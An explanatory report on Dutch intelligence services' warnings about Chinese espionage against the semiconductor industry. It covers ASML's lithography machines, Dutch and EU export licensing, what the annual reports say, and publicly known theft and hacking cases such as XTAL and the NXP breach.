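# Dutch intelligence warnings about Chinese targeting of the semiconductor industry

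## The intelligence services, the chip industry and export licences

The Netherlands has two intelligence and security services. The General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) is civilian and belongs to the interior ministry, while the Military Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD) belongs to the defence ministry. Each publishes an annual report, and for years both have named China as the main threat to Dutch economic security, that is, to keeping the economy safe from theft of knowledge, risky dependence and disruption by other states. Both list the chip industry among China's targets. ASML of Veldhoven, the industry's largest Dutch company, makes the machines that print circuits on silicon and needs a government licence to export the more advanced ones. Whether the warnings help to explain that requirement depends partly on what the services can disclose and partly on the purpose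 of an export licence.

### Two services and one secret order

Both services work under the Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017. In its annual report for 2025, the AIVD lists its six tasks under the law: investigating people and organisations that pose a threat, vetting people for sensitive posts, promoting security measures, gathering intelligence about other countries, writing threat and risk analyses, and checking names against its files. It therefore spies abroad and also advises Dutch companies on protecting their own secrets. The AIVD has more than 2,800 staff.

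The MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, studies foreign militaries and their weapons, supports Dutch missions and looks for spies and extremists who threaten the defence organisation. It also researches economic security, including threats to the chip industry. Its public annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), lists semiconductors, quantum technology and aerospace as fields in which the Netherlands holds a unique position that other states threaten through espionage and takeovers.

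Both services are concerned about China, for overlapping reasons. The AIVD stresses the harm to companies' capacity to innovate and earn, and also deals with Chinese espionage and interference on Dutch soil. The MIVD also considers how the Chinese armed forces, which are modernising and putting pressure on Taiwan, could use the knowledge China obtains. Advanced chips are used in both commercial products and weapons, so strictly dividing the work would make little sense, and the services investigate the Chinese threat jointly. Parts of the China chapters in their two reports on 2025 match almost word for word, so a warning that appears in both does not amount to two independent findings.

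The Integrated Intelligence and Security Order (GA I&V in Dutch) sets out which countries and themes both services investigate, although the law also lets them investigate threats that the order does not mention. The prime minister, who is also minister of General Affairs, adopts the order together with the ministers of the Interior and Defence, after they consult the ministers of Justice and Security and of Foreign Affairs. The current order runs until the end of 2026. Its content is secret, but the AIVD publishes its research priorities in a letter each December.

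Ministers largely decide where the services look, and the services report what they find there. The space given to China in the annual reports therefore reflects the government's existing priorities as well as the size of the threat, and an outsider cannot separate the two without seeing the order.

### What leaves the building

Most of what the services learn never becomes public. They send classified reports to ministries and other parts of government. These reports can include the details policymakers need to judge a claim, such as its source and how sure the analysts are. The AIVD issued 363 intelligence reports in 2025.

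An official report, or *ambtsbericht*, has the narrower purpose of formally notifying an authority that can act on the matter. The public prosecutor can use one to open a case, and a military commander can use one to take measures against a soldier. In an example the MIVD gives from 2025, a minor had mapped the digital networks of embassies and other organisations in The Hague at the request of a pro-Russian hacker group. The MIVD sent an *ambtsbericht*, and the police made arrests. The AIVD issued 93 such reports that year, 20 more than in 2024, including 30 jointly with the MIVD. At least eleven concerned jihadist violence. The AIVD gives no figure for China, so the total does not show how often intelligence about Chinese activity led to action.

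Journalists and most members of parliament see the services' findings in the public annual report. The 2017 act requires the responsible ministers to send this report to parliament before 1 May each year and to omit the means a service used in specific cases, its secret sources and its current level of knowledge. Ministers can give parliament these details in confidence, but the public report contains mostly conclusions. For example, the AIVD writes that in 2025 it and the MIVD again disrupted a number of unwanted attempts to acquire knowledge or technology, but it names no company, product or country in that passage. Readers of the public report cannot tell how strong the evidence for such a statement is.

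### The machines

A chip consists of many patterned layers on a slice of silicon called a wafer. To make a layer, the manufacturer coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material and puts it in a lithography machine. The machine shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern, and its optics project a reduced image of the pattern onto the wafer. The light changes the coating where it lands, and other machines then etch away or add material following the exposed pattern. The manufacturer repeats this cycle dozens of times, and each new layer must align with those below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

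How fine a pattern the machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a factor that depends on the process. To make smaller features, a manufacturer can improve the process, build bigger optics or use shorter-wavelength light.

The two main families of lithography machine differ in the wavelength of light they use. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35 and allows lines about 38 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and their standard version prints lines of about 13 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it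 has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. The machine generates this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

Chipmakers still use DUV for most layers, even in advanced chips. They can also make patterns finer than a single DUV exposure allows by splitting them over several exposures, though this takes longer and produces more faulty chips. A country without EUV machines can therefore still make fairly advanced chips if it has good DUV machines, which is why the dispute about exports to China extended to DUV.

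ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. In DUV it competes with the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon but dominates the advanced end. TrendForce, a market research firm, describes its hold on advanced lithography as a near monopoly. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, does not expect Chinese manufacturers to change that soon. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he said their progress was not significant. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, China's chipmakers have few alternatives to ASML.

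That dependence is the main reason the Netherlands attracts attention. The MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2024* (2025) states that China relies on unique Dutch knowledge for an important part of its chip production capacity. Some of the relevant knowledge is held outside Veldhoven, because ASML assembles its machines from parts that it develops with specialised suppliers, among them the German optics maker Zeiss and the Dutch industrial group VDL. Someone who wants to know how a component works can target the supplier as well as ASML, and a smaller company will often have less money to spend on security.

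China was also ASML's largest market in the third quarter of 2025, accounting for 42% of sales, up from 27% the quarter before, according to Bloomberg figures reported by TrendForce. TrendForce describes the 42% as a share of total net sales, but it probably excludes servicing income, because ASML's regional breakdown normally covers only machines. One of the machines ASML could still sell to China at the time was the Twinscan NXT:1980Di, a DUV immersion model, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

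The 42% figure is more than a year old and very likely too high for 2026. In October 2025, Fouquet said he expected Chinese demand and ASML's sales there to "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). Meanwhile, demand for AI chips has raised ASML's total sales, which reached €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against about €7.5 billion a year earlier, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026). If sales in China fell as Fouquet expected while the total rose by half, China's share must have dropped sharply.

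ASML in turn depends on Chinese rare earths for critical components, according to TrendForce, and China tightened its export controls on rare earths in 2025. Both Dutch services treat this kind of reliance as a threat to economic security in its own right.

### How an export licence works

Trade policy belongs to the European Union, so a Dutch minister needs a basis in EU law to block a sale to China. That basis is the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses and lists them by technical specification in an annex. A company needs a licence from its own member state to export a listed item outside the EU.

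The list mostly copies what governments have agreed in international export-control groups, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement. That group has 42 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus, so a single member can block an addition.

Small technical details in the list determine which machines need a licence. In early 2023, the entry for lithography covered every machine with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, including EUV machines. It covered other machines only if they could print features of 45 nanometres or less, as calculated using the formula above with k fixed at 0.35. For an immersion DUV machine, that gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. The most capable DUV machines therefore stayed just outside the list, although chipmakers were using them to print much finer patterns.

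A member state that wants to go further can use Article 9 of the regulation, which allows it to require a licence for unlisted dual-use items, or to prohibit their export, for reasons of public security or human rights. It has to notify the European Commission and the other member states. The Netherlands has used this power for chipmaking equipment since 2023. Protecting a Dutch company's lead over its competitors is not a permitted ground, so a minister who wants a national control has to justify it in public on security grounds. Intelligence assessments are an obvious source for such an argument.

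The exporter applies to the CDIU, the Dutch customs office that handles export licences. The application describes the item, the buyer and the end user, and usually includes a statement from the end user about what the item is for. The CDIU processes the application and passes sensitive cases to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The minister in charge of foreign trade is responsible for the decision, and weighs international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that the item ends up with someone other than the stated end user. The minister can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. A licence requirement can therefore amount to a ban on exports to a country if the minister refuses every application for that country.

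Intelligence can inform decisions on individual applications and the decision to require a licence at all. If the services know something about a particular buyer, that can settle an application. They already work with customs on goods for weapons of mass destruction, and the MIVD writes that the two services several times kept equipment from reaching countries of concern in 2025. A general warning in an annual report contains little about any one buyer and can at most support the case for a licence requirement.

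### Theft and trade

If a Chinese service steals a design from ASML, the company is the victim, and the state responds with counter-intelligence and criminal law. An export control, by contrast, stops an otherwise legal sale that both parties want, so ASML loses a customer if the minister refuses a licence.

The services often write of "unwanted technology transfer", a term that makes the difference between legal and illegal transfers easy to miss. It covers illegal transfers of sensitive knowledge or goods to another state as well as legal ones that the government considers harmful. In its report on 2024, the MIVD says it also looks at open and legal activities, such as investment and scientific research. It argues that China's ability to enlist any citizen, company or institution in intelligence work, which the services call its whole-of-society approach, blurs the line between ordinary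 exchange and spying. Some conduct does fall between the two, such as hiring away an engineer with sensitive knowledge or buying a controlled machine through a front company in a third country.

Both services expect other states to turn more to covert means as technology becomes harder to acquire legally. This complicates the case for export controls, which could reduce the number of machines that reach China but increase the number of attempts to steal their designs. Espionage could therefore rise after 2023 even if the controls were working as intended.

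Evidence that China steals Dutch chip secrets may support a broader claim about what China wants and how far it will go to get it, but it does not by itself justify refusing an export licence. To refuse one, the minister needs a reason that concerns the machine and its buyer, such as the military use of the chips the machine would make.

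## What the annual reports say about China and chips

The reports on 2021 to 2025 differ on what China threatens and in how much information they give about chips. The MIVD is usually more specific than the AIVD. The MIVD's *Openbaar Jaarverslag 2021* (2022) names the kinds of Dutch chip knowledge that China wants, and its *Openbaar Jaarverslag 2022* (2023) lists the ways China tries to get it. The MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2023* (2024) adds the outcome of a joint inquiry with the AIVD into spying on the chip sector.

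| Report on | AIVD | MIVD |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | China the greatest threat to economic security; it seeks semiconductors in particular | China's economic methods and spying the greatest threat to economic security; it seeks Dutch knowledge of lithography, radio-frequency technology and photonic chips |
| 2022 | China the greatest threat to economic security and to knowledge security; semiconductors among the key technologies it seeks | Chip companies a target of Chinese espionage; five methods listed |
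| 2023 | China the biggest state threat besides Russia; the China chapter mentions high-tech companies but not chips | Broad Chinese espionage threat to the chip industry in several countries |
| 2024 | China the greatest threat to economic security and to knowledge security | Semiconductors among the Dutch strengths that Russia, China and Iran threaten |
| 2025 | Chinese threat "broadened and deepened"; semiconductors appear in the resilience chapter, which concerns several states | Semiconductors among the unique Dutch fields that other states threaten |

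The passages on China in the reports on 2021, 2022 and 2023 do not mention ASML. The MIVD comes closest by mentioning lithography in its report on 2021. Dutch knowledge of lithography is largely held by ASML and its suppliers, so the MIVD probably means ASML. This is less certain where the services mention only semiconductors, because they could also mean the chipmaker NXP, the equipment maker ASM International or a university laboratory.

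### What China is ranked against

In its report on 2021, the AIVD calls China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security. In its report on 2022, it repeats this and also calls China the greatest threat to knowledge security, the protection of sensitive research and expertise, chiefly at universities and institutes, against unwanted transfer. The AIVD again ranks China first on both counts in its report on 2024.

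In the foreword to the report on 2023, the AIVD's director-general, Erik Akerboom, calls China the biggest state threat besides Russia. He is comparing threats to the country as a whole, not just to its economy, at a time when Russia was waging war in Ukraine. His ranking does not mean that the AIVD had come to see China as less of a danger to the economy.

In its report on 2021, the MIVD writes that China's use of legal and illegal economic means, together with espionage, is the greatest threat to economic security. In its report on 2022, it also calls China the largest cyber threat in quantitative terms, because no other state has as many hackers and targets, or as wide a variety of them.

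Neither service explains how it weighs one state against another. A ranking gives the order of the threats but not their size, so China could stay first while the threat it poses grew or shrank. The AIVD's report on 2025 describes the threat as "broadened and deepened", as quoted in Cursor's *AIVD continues to warn against knowledge theft*. Outsiders cannot check this claim without a yearly count of Chinese attempts.

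### From possible target to target

In its report on 2021, the MIVD writes that the semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries run the risk of becoming targets of Chinese espionage. In its report on 2022, it describes companies and institutes in these sectors as targets. The MIVD gives no reason for the change. It may have learned something new, since it investigated espionage in several technology sectors with the AIVD in 2022, or it may just have worded the sentence differently.

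The foreword to the report on 2022 adds quantum technology to the list. It also states that the MIVD detected and prevented several Chinese attempts to obtain technology that year, but does not name the sectors. The foreword gives a specific finding only for the space sector, where the MIVD judges that China is probably trying to acquire Dutch knowledge and goods, partly by getting around export restrictions.

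In their joint inquiry of 2023, the two Dutch services looked at the semiconductor industry in particular, which makes their findings stronger evidence than a list of attractive sectors. They concluded that Chinese intelligence services pose a broad espionage threat to the industry in several countries, including the Netherlands. According to the MIVD, Dutch chip companies have to reckon with hacking, insiders and spies who work through personal contact. This is advice about what companies should expect, and the MIVD does not say how many attempts there were or whether any succeeded.

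The AIVD's report on 2021 mentions semiconductors under economic security, a heading that covers lawful takeovers and exports as well as theft. The espionage chapter names communication, space and maritime technology as the fields in which the AIVD had established Chinese interest. The sentence about semiconductors is therefore weaker evidence of spying on chip companies than it seems when quoted alone.

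The reports on 2025 link China to chips even less directly. Erasmus Magazine's *AIVD continues to warn about knowledge theft* (2026) gives quantum technology and semiconductors as the AIVD's examples of knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere and that other countries want. It separately mentions China as a country that tries to acquire such knowledge. The MIVD's section on economic security also refers to other states in general. The MIVD's report on 2024 is more specific about China's dependence on Dutch knowledge for chip production, but groups China with Russia and Iran when it describes the threat.

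### How China obtains knowledge

In its report on 2022, the MIVD writes that China wants an independent chip industry and is therefore interested in Dutch semiconductor companies. The methods it lists are espionage (including hacking), the use of insiders, takeovers, evasion of export restrictions and reverse engineering. Elsewhere, the services add the recruitment of experts and the funding of students. The AIVD divides its list for 2022 into legitimate methods, such as investment, takeovers and academic cooperation, and illegitimate ones, such as espionage, covert investment and illegal exports.

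In 2023, Chinese groups often attacked the devices that connect a company's internal network to the internet, such as routers and remote-access equipment, sometimes exploiting a flaw on the day it became public. According to the MIVD, hackers first gain access to many networks automatically and only later decide which are relevant to China. A chip company may therefore be hacked without having been chosen for its chips, so the number of attacks on the sector would be a poor measure of China's interest in it. The AIVD's report on 2021 describes another method, in which hackers break into a supplier to reach its customer.

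An insider already has access to the information. The MIVD's definition includes resentful current or former employees and malicious business partners, and the AIVD gives the example of foreign employees. Until May 2025, Dutch espionage law mainly protected state secrets, although stealing trade secrets was already illegal. The law was then widened to cover other sensitive information passed to a foreign government, a change the AIVD had noted was being prepared in its report on 2021. The AIVD's own definition of espionage was already broader, covering information that another country obtains covertly or unlawfully.

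Recruitment is mostly legal. The MIVD writes that China hires international experts on militarily relevant subjects and sends talented students and professionals abroad to gather knowledge. An engineer may legally accept a job in China but may not bring confidential files.

Studying abroad on a Chinese scholarship is also legal. The AIVD is concerned that China uses scholarships to create obligations it can call on later. In its report on 2021, the AIVD adds that this does not mean all students and researchers intend to spy or were sent to do so. According to Erasmus Magazine, the AIVD similarly writes in its report on 2025 that students do not necessarily arrive as spies but can come under pressure to share what they have learned.

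In 2020, the MIVD first found that China was gathering militarily relevant knowledge through Chinese PhD students at Dutch technical universities. These students had ties to Chinese universities that help develop weapons and are linked to the armed forces. In 2022, the MIVD found that China was hiding such ties better in response to Western scrutiny. If so, universities will learn less than they used to by checking where applicants previously studied.

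Takeovers give the buyer patents, equipment and staff all at once. The AIVD states that takeovers are not espionage, although they can harm the Dutch economy. A takeover is legal unless the government has grounds to block it, but an investor who conceals who is behind the purchase may be breaking the law. In 2022, the two services linked investments in the Netherlands to Chinese government bodies that help develop China's high-tech industry. Such a link is a reason to look closely at a deal, but it does not show that the aim was to move technology to China, because the Chinese state supports so much of the country's technology sector that ordinary investments will often have one too.

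Evading export rules, for example by giving a false destination, is illegal. In 2022, the MIVD identified several front companies that China used to acquire militarily relevant technology. The agency does not say whether any of them sought chip technology.

Reverse engineering means taking a product apart to work out how to make it. EU law on trade secrets generally allows this if the buyer acquired the product lawfully and no contract forbids it, though patents can still prevent the sale of a copy. The MIVD refers specifically to technology that China can import without a licence. Reverse engineering is the only method on its list in which know-how leaks through a lawful sale of equipment, and a licence requirement could stop that sale. The MIVD does not name the technology, so the passage is not evidence that anyone had copied an ASML machine.

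### Why the services treat chips as a military matter

In its report on 2021, the AIVD writes that China lacks the advanced chips its technology sector needs to grow. The MIVD's report on the same year describes a military motive. China depends heavily on foreign suppliers of semiconductor technology and has made an independent industry a priority. To develop military technology on its own, it seeks foreign expertise, including Dutch knowledge of lithography, radio-frequency technology and photonic integrated circuits (chips that use light instead of electrical signals). Radio-frequency chips are used in radar and military communications as well as in mobile phones.

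In its report on 2022, the AIVD writes that China wants to be technologically independent and to have armed forces as good as any other country's by 2049. It says both goals require economic growth and advanced technology, such as semiconductors, artificial intelligence and quantum technology. A year later, the AIVD adds that a stronger Chinese military would be more capable of taking control of Taiwan.

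Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, civilian companies and institutes work closely with the armed forces. The MIVD writes that in priority sectors the civilian and military sides can in effect no longer be told apart, and that this makes Dutch export controls hard to carry out. If that is right, a buyer's civilian status gives a Dutch exporter little assurance that its products will not be put to military use.

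China's aims are the best-supported part of this reasoning, because its government has published many of them. It is harder to show what Dutch technology contributes to Chinese weapons. The China chapters in the MIVD's annual reports on 2021 to 2023 do not identify a weapon that contains chips made with Dutch equipment. In the report on 2023, the MIVD writes only that militarily relevant knowledge can help China build up its armed forces and can affect the global balance of power. That is a reasonable ground for concern about China's chip industry as a whole, but it is less useful for judging a particular sale.

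### The whole-of-society argument

In its report on 2022, the AIVD says that under its whole-of-society approach, China can enlist companies, universities and the army, as well as Chinese students and employees living in the Netherlands.

In its report on 2023, the AIVD writes that a new counter-espionage law China adopted that year requires all Chinese citizens, including those abroad, to contribute to national security. The Chinese authorities could therefore call on students, academics, businesses and interest groups in the Netherlands. The MIVD describes the law a little more cautiously, writing that it makes all Chinese people responsible "in theory".

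The MIVD's qualification matters because a law of this kind gives the authorities a way to pressure people, but does not show how often they use it or how many people comply. The AIVD writes that China may ask or force people with a Chinese background to gather information, which makes them possible victims as well as possible spies.

The argument is strongest as a warning against relying on the absence of a formal link to an intelligence service, since a Chinese company without one could still receive an order it cannot refuse. But it does not help a university or a chip company distinguish between Chinese applicants, because it applies to every Chinese citizen equally. For that, they would need information about the person, such as an undisclosed tie to a military university.

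### The joint threat assessments

The two services also publish threat assessments of state actors with the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV), the first in February 2021. A summary in openresearch.amsterdam's *Who threatens our safety, and how?* mentions dozens of Chinese students who had obtained PhDs in militarily relevant technology at Dutch universities and had direct ties to the Chinese armed forces or defence industry.

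This closely resembles the MIVD's 2020 finding, which the service repeated in its reports on 2021 and 2022. The three publications probably draw at least partly on the same investigation. Unlike the annual reports, the assessment gives a sense of scale. "Dozens" is a small share of the Chinese students in the Netherlands, although a few people in the right laboratories could pass on a great deal.

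The second assessment, of November 2022, paid particular attention to economic security. According to the AIVD, it described three dangers:

- Other states could gain too much influence over vital sectors, such as telecommunications, energy and the port of Rotterdam, through takeovers and investments.
- The Netherlands could become too dependent on another country for strategic resources, such as Chinese rare earths or Russian gas.
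- Companies, institutes and scientists could lose advanced knowledge through espionage or cooperation, or other states could use them to get around export restrictions and sanctions.

Chip technology falls mainly under the third danger, but the second also affects the chip industry because it needs rare earths. According to the summary in openresearch.amsterdam's *Threat assessment Security services 2022*, the services said the threat to economic security was old but had become more pronounced in recent years.

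### What the press left out and added

In April 2022, Cursor, the news site at Eindhoven University of Technology, a few kilometres from ASML, covered both services' reports on 2021. Cursor's *AIVD* mentions Chinese interest in communication, space and maritime technology, which comes from the AIVD's espionage chapter, but leaves out the passages on semiconductors. Its headline called China the biggest threat to knowledge security, whereas the AIVD's ranking that year was for economic security.

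A year later, Akerboom, the AIVD's director-general, was blunter than his service's reports. He told the Associated Press (2023) that China tries to steal Dutch technology every day and sends students and scientists to take knowledge from vulnerable places. The report he was presenting states that China targets Dutch companies, institutes and scientists "on a regular basis", and lists lawful investment and academic cooperation among China's methods. His remark about students also lacks the previous year's caveat that not all of them come to spy.

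*China greatest threat to Dutch economic security, Dutch intelligence says*, a news report carried by Investing.com, keeps more of the same edition's balance. It quotes the AIVD's statement that Chinese companies and institutes are sometimes valued partners, and it mentions both the legal and the illegal methods.

The AIVD's China chapter mentioned semiconductors only as one example of a key technology, and named neither ASML nor lithography. The Associated Press report suggests a more specific warning about ASML's machines, because it followed Akerboom's remarks with the government's plans, announced earlier that year, for additional restrictions on chipmaking equipment. ASML was the company with the most at stake in those plans.

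## Known cases and the strength of the public evidence

The most direct official claim about chips comes from the MIVD, which writes in its report on 2024 that China tried in several ways that year to acquire crucial Dutch semiconductor technology, from espionage to recruiting companies' experts. The MIVD does not name any company that China hacked or approached, so outsiders have to check the claim against cases that companies, courts and journalists have made public. These cases show that people have stolen secrets from Dutch chip companies, at least twice from ASML and once from NXP. The evidence that the Chinese state was behind the thefts is much weaker, and neither company has reported serious financial damage. The Dutch services have firmly attributed only one of the cases below to China, and it concerns a defence network.

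| Case | What was taken | By whom | How it came to light | Who ties it to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's US subsidiary, 2015 | Source code for mask software | Employees working with a start-up, XTAL | ASML found it and sued | Some researchers and press; ASML disagrees |
| ASML in China, disclosed 2023 | Technical data on lithography machines | One employee | ASML's annual report | No court or service, and not ASML |
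| NXP, 2017–2020 | Chip designs and other intellectual property, reportedly | The hacker group Chimera | Inquiry into a hack at an airline | Researchers and press, as a suspicion |
| Dutch defence network, 2023 | Not stated | Chinese state hackers | The MIVD found the malware | The MIVD and AIVD |

### The XTAL case

In 2015, employees of Brion, ASML's software subsidiary in Silicon Valley, stole source code and other trade secrets for XTAL, a start-up that former ASML employees had founded the year before. VOA reported that they took "large files" on memory sticks. The code was for Process Window Enhancement, software that adjusts the pattern on a mask so that it still prints correctly when focus or exposure varies slightly. XTAL wanted to sell a competing product to one of ASML's South Korean customers, which had also invested in the start-up.

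ASML discovered the theft itself and sued in 2016. In November 2018, a Californian jury found XTAL liable for misappropriating trade secrets and for inducing employees to break their contracts. In its final judgment in May 2019, the court awarded ASML $845 million. ASML could not collect it because XTAL was bankrupt, but was due to receive most of XTAL's intellectual property. The award mainly reflects the research costs XTAL saved, so it is a poor measure of ASML's losses. ASML said it had suffered hardly any actual damage, because this line of software brought in less than 1% of its revenue and XTAL's deal with the South Korean customer had fallen through.

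In April 2019, the Dutch newspaper Financieele Dagblad described the case as Chinese espionage, based on court documents and its own research. *Chinese spies steal secrets from Dutch chip maker ASML* (DutchNews.nl, 2019) summarizes the newspaper's claims that the thieves were senior research staff with indirect ties to China's science ministry, and that they had also taken price strategies and user manuals. ASML (2019) rejected the description of the case as espionage the same day. Its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said that "a handful of our own employees" had robbed the company to enrich themselves, and that they were not all Chinese. Six days later, ASML's board said there was no evidence of direct Chinese government involvement, citing the court case and work by outside investigators.

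These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone can have indirect ties to a ministry without acting on its orders, and a lack of evidence for direct involvement does not rule out looser encouragement. ASML also had a reason to play the matter down, since Wennink said the company resented any suggestion that the case should affect its business in China. But the known facts fit a commercial motive well. XTAL had funding from South Korea as well as China, and its intended customer was South Korean. The jury ruled on XTAL's conduct and had no reason to decide whether China was involved.

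Some of the knowledge may have reached China anyway. According to Computable, a technology news site, the leader of the group moved to China and set up a company there that builds on the stolen secrets. If so, China gained from the theft, but this does not mean its government ordered it.

### The theft ASML disclosed in 2023

In its February 2023 annual report, ASML disclosed that an employee at one of its sites in China had stolen data about its intellectual property. By then it had dismissed the employee. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*, the data concerned lithography machines and came from an internal system for managing product information. The theft was therefore closer to ASML's main business than the XTAL case.

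After a first investigation, ASML judged that the theft was not material, meaning that it did not expect the theft to affect its financial results. Computable points out that China could still benefit. If the data helped a Chinese manufacturer build a machine that ASML is not allowed to sell in China, ASML would lose no sales there. ASML informed the authorities because the theft may have broken export rules. It did not identify the employee or say how the theft had happened.

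*Beyond Borders* (Girardi and Horan, 2026), a study of Chinese interference in Dutch industry, cites an October 2023 report in the Dutch newspaper NRC about a former ASML employee who went to work for the Chinese technology company Huawei after allegedly taking company secrets. This is probably the same person. The job would have given the employee an opportunity to pass on the data, but it does not show that Huawei or the Chinese government had asked for it.

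According to its annual report, ASML recorded 2,800 cybersecurity incidents in 2022, not counting phishing attempts, and had about 300 people working on cybersecurity, up from ten a decade earlier. These figures are consistent with frequent attempts to steal the company's secrets, but the total covers incidents of every kind, so it does not show how many were the work of Chinese state hackers.

### Two years inside NXP

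NRC reported in November 2023 that a hacker group called Chimera had access to the chipmaker NXP's network for more than two years, from late 2017 to early 2020. According to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*, the group copied large amounts of sensitive data, but it is not clear which designs or software it took. SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* notes that NXP has confirmed it lost intellectual property. The company had already mentioned the breach in several annual reports and said it did not expect a material effect.

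NXP found the intruders partly by luck and might otherwise have taken even longer. Hackers had broken into the reservation systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline, in September 2019. While investigating that attack, the security company Fox-IT noticed connections coming from NXP's network.

Researchers and journalists describe Chimera as Chinese, but its link to the government is less certain. *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' record of cyber operations, lists China as the "suspected" state sponsor and the Dutch government's reaction as unknown. Chimera's choice of targets is some evidence that it worked for a state. It also attacked seven Taiwanese chip companies, according to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*. A commercial rival might want their designs but would have little use for an airline's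 bookings, which an intelligence service could use to track people's travel. State direction therefore seems more likely here than in either ASML case, although Chimera could also have worked for several clients.

### A firm attribution outside the chip industry

In February 2024, the Dutch services were much more definite about another case. The MIVD had found advanced malware on a Dutch defence unit's network, which hackers had accessed in 2023. The malware, COATHANGER, targets FortiGate systems, which organisations use to let people work remotely over a secure connection. The MIVD concluded from its own intelligence that a Chinese state actor was responsible. This was the first time the Dutch services had publicly attributed cyber espionage to China, according to Reuters' *Spy agency says Chinese hackers are targeting Dutch hi-tech industries* (2024).

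It was also the first time the MIVD had published a technical report on the methods of Chinese hackers. Other FortiGate users could use the report to find out whether they were victims too, but not to check who was behind the attack, because the MIVD did not publish the intelligence behind its conclusion. The attribution is firm in the sense that the MIVD publicly committed itself to a specific conclusion about a specific incident, which it has not done for the thefts at ASML or NXP.

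Four months later, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices* that the campaign was far more extensive than previously known. In its report on 2025, the MIVD describes another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, which gained access to routers at smaller Dutch hosting providers. The two services and their foreign partners published a report attributing that group's activities as well. These cases are good evidence that the Chinese state hacks Dutch organisations. They make it more plausible that the state also hacks chip companies, but they cannot establish who was behind a particular theft.

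### New warnings and China's denial

On 7 October 2026, the two services warned that Chinese attacks through edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, would become much more common in the coming years. The warning, AIVD's *Cyber Advisory Edge devices systematically targeted by Chinese cyber threat actors* (2026), is meant to help organisations protect themselves. The services' recommendations include using several layers of security to slow down an intruder who gets past the first, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meer Chinese cyberaanvallen verwacht* (2026).

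In its report on 2025, the MIVD had already predicted an increase for 2026. It had found that several parts of the same Chinese army unit were competing to find flaws in one type of edge device. This finding is unusually specific evidence of state involvement in hacking, though not of a particular interest in chips.

China's embassy in The Hague replied that the Netherlands was smearing China's image by claiming that Chinese hackers would step up their attacks, according to Nieuws.nl's *China protesteert tegen Nederlandse waarschuwingen over hack* (2026). The denial is weak evidence, because a government would probably issue one whether or not the accusation was true. But the Dutch claim it disputed was a forecast, which nobody can check yet.

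No new theft of Dutch chip secrets linked to China seems to have become public in 2026, up to early December. The closest thing to a new case came in June, when, according to Tom's Hardware, ASML rejected as baseless a US government concern that one of its EUV machines had reached China in breach of export controls. If the concern were justified, the machine would have been exported illegally, but that alone would not show that anyone had stolen ASML's knowledge.

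### The Hague Centre's risk rating

*Beyond Borders*, a study by Girardi and Horan of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, appeared in July 2026. It rates the risk of Chinese interference as very high for the Dutch chip industry, high for the maritime industry and moderate to high for aerospace. Girardi and Horan wrote it for the China Knowledge Network, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs funds and helps to manage, but they alone are responsible for the content.

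For each industry, Girardi and Horan consider why China would be interested, how it could gain access, which methods it would probably use and what harm could follow. They then score eight indicators from 1 to 5, using open sources and interviews with experts and people from industry, most of them anonymous. Four indicators concern probability:

- the industry's relevance to China's goals
- evidence of past interference
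- how easily China could gain access
- weaknesses in the industry

The other four concern the possible impact on the economy, technology, supply chains and security.

Only one of the eight indicators directly measures whether interference has happened before, so an industry can receive a high rating largely because it is important and vulnerable. That is a sensible way to decide what to protect first, but a "very high" rating does not show that Chinese espionage is widespread in the industry.

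Girardi and Horan's evidence of past theft comes mainly from press reports on XTAL, NXP and the employee who went to Huawei. They use "China" for actions that the state directs or sanctions, and argue that President Xi Jinping's control blurs the line between private citizens and the government. They present XTAL as an example of Beijing using interference to coerce employees into stealing information, but do not mention in that passage that ASML concluded there was no evidence of direct government involvement. They do mention that XTAL's founder later moved to Beijing, but this is not enough to establish that the government was behind the theft.

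Girardi and Horan also discuss Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, is partly state-owned. The Dutch government intervened in Nexperia in September 2025. They write that the government believed Wingtech was siphoning off intellectual property and moving production to China. The case supports the intelligence services' concern about takeovers rather than their claims about espionage.

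Girardi and Horan note that the MIVD's report on 2024 had already identified all three industries as targets of Chinese espionage, but they chose the industries for their economic importance and vulnerability. Their ratings do not depend on secret intelligence. The study therefore does more than repeat the annual reports, but it does not independently confirm them, because its main examples of theft from chip companies were already public and their link to the state is uncertain.

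### Why so few cases are public

In its report on 2025, the MIVD estimates that probably only a limited part of Chinese cyber operations against Dutch interests is detected and countered. The estimate covers all Dutch interests, not just chips, and leaves out other methods, such as recruiting employees. Because it counts only operations that were both detected and countered, the share detected could be higher. The MIVD does not give a percentage or explain how it reached the estimate.

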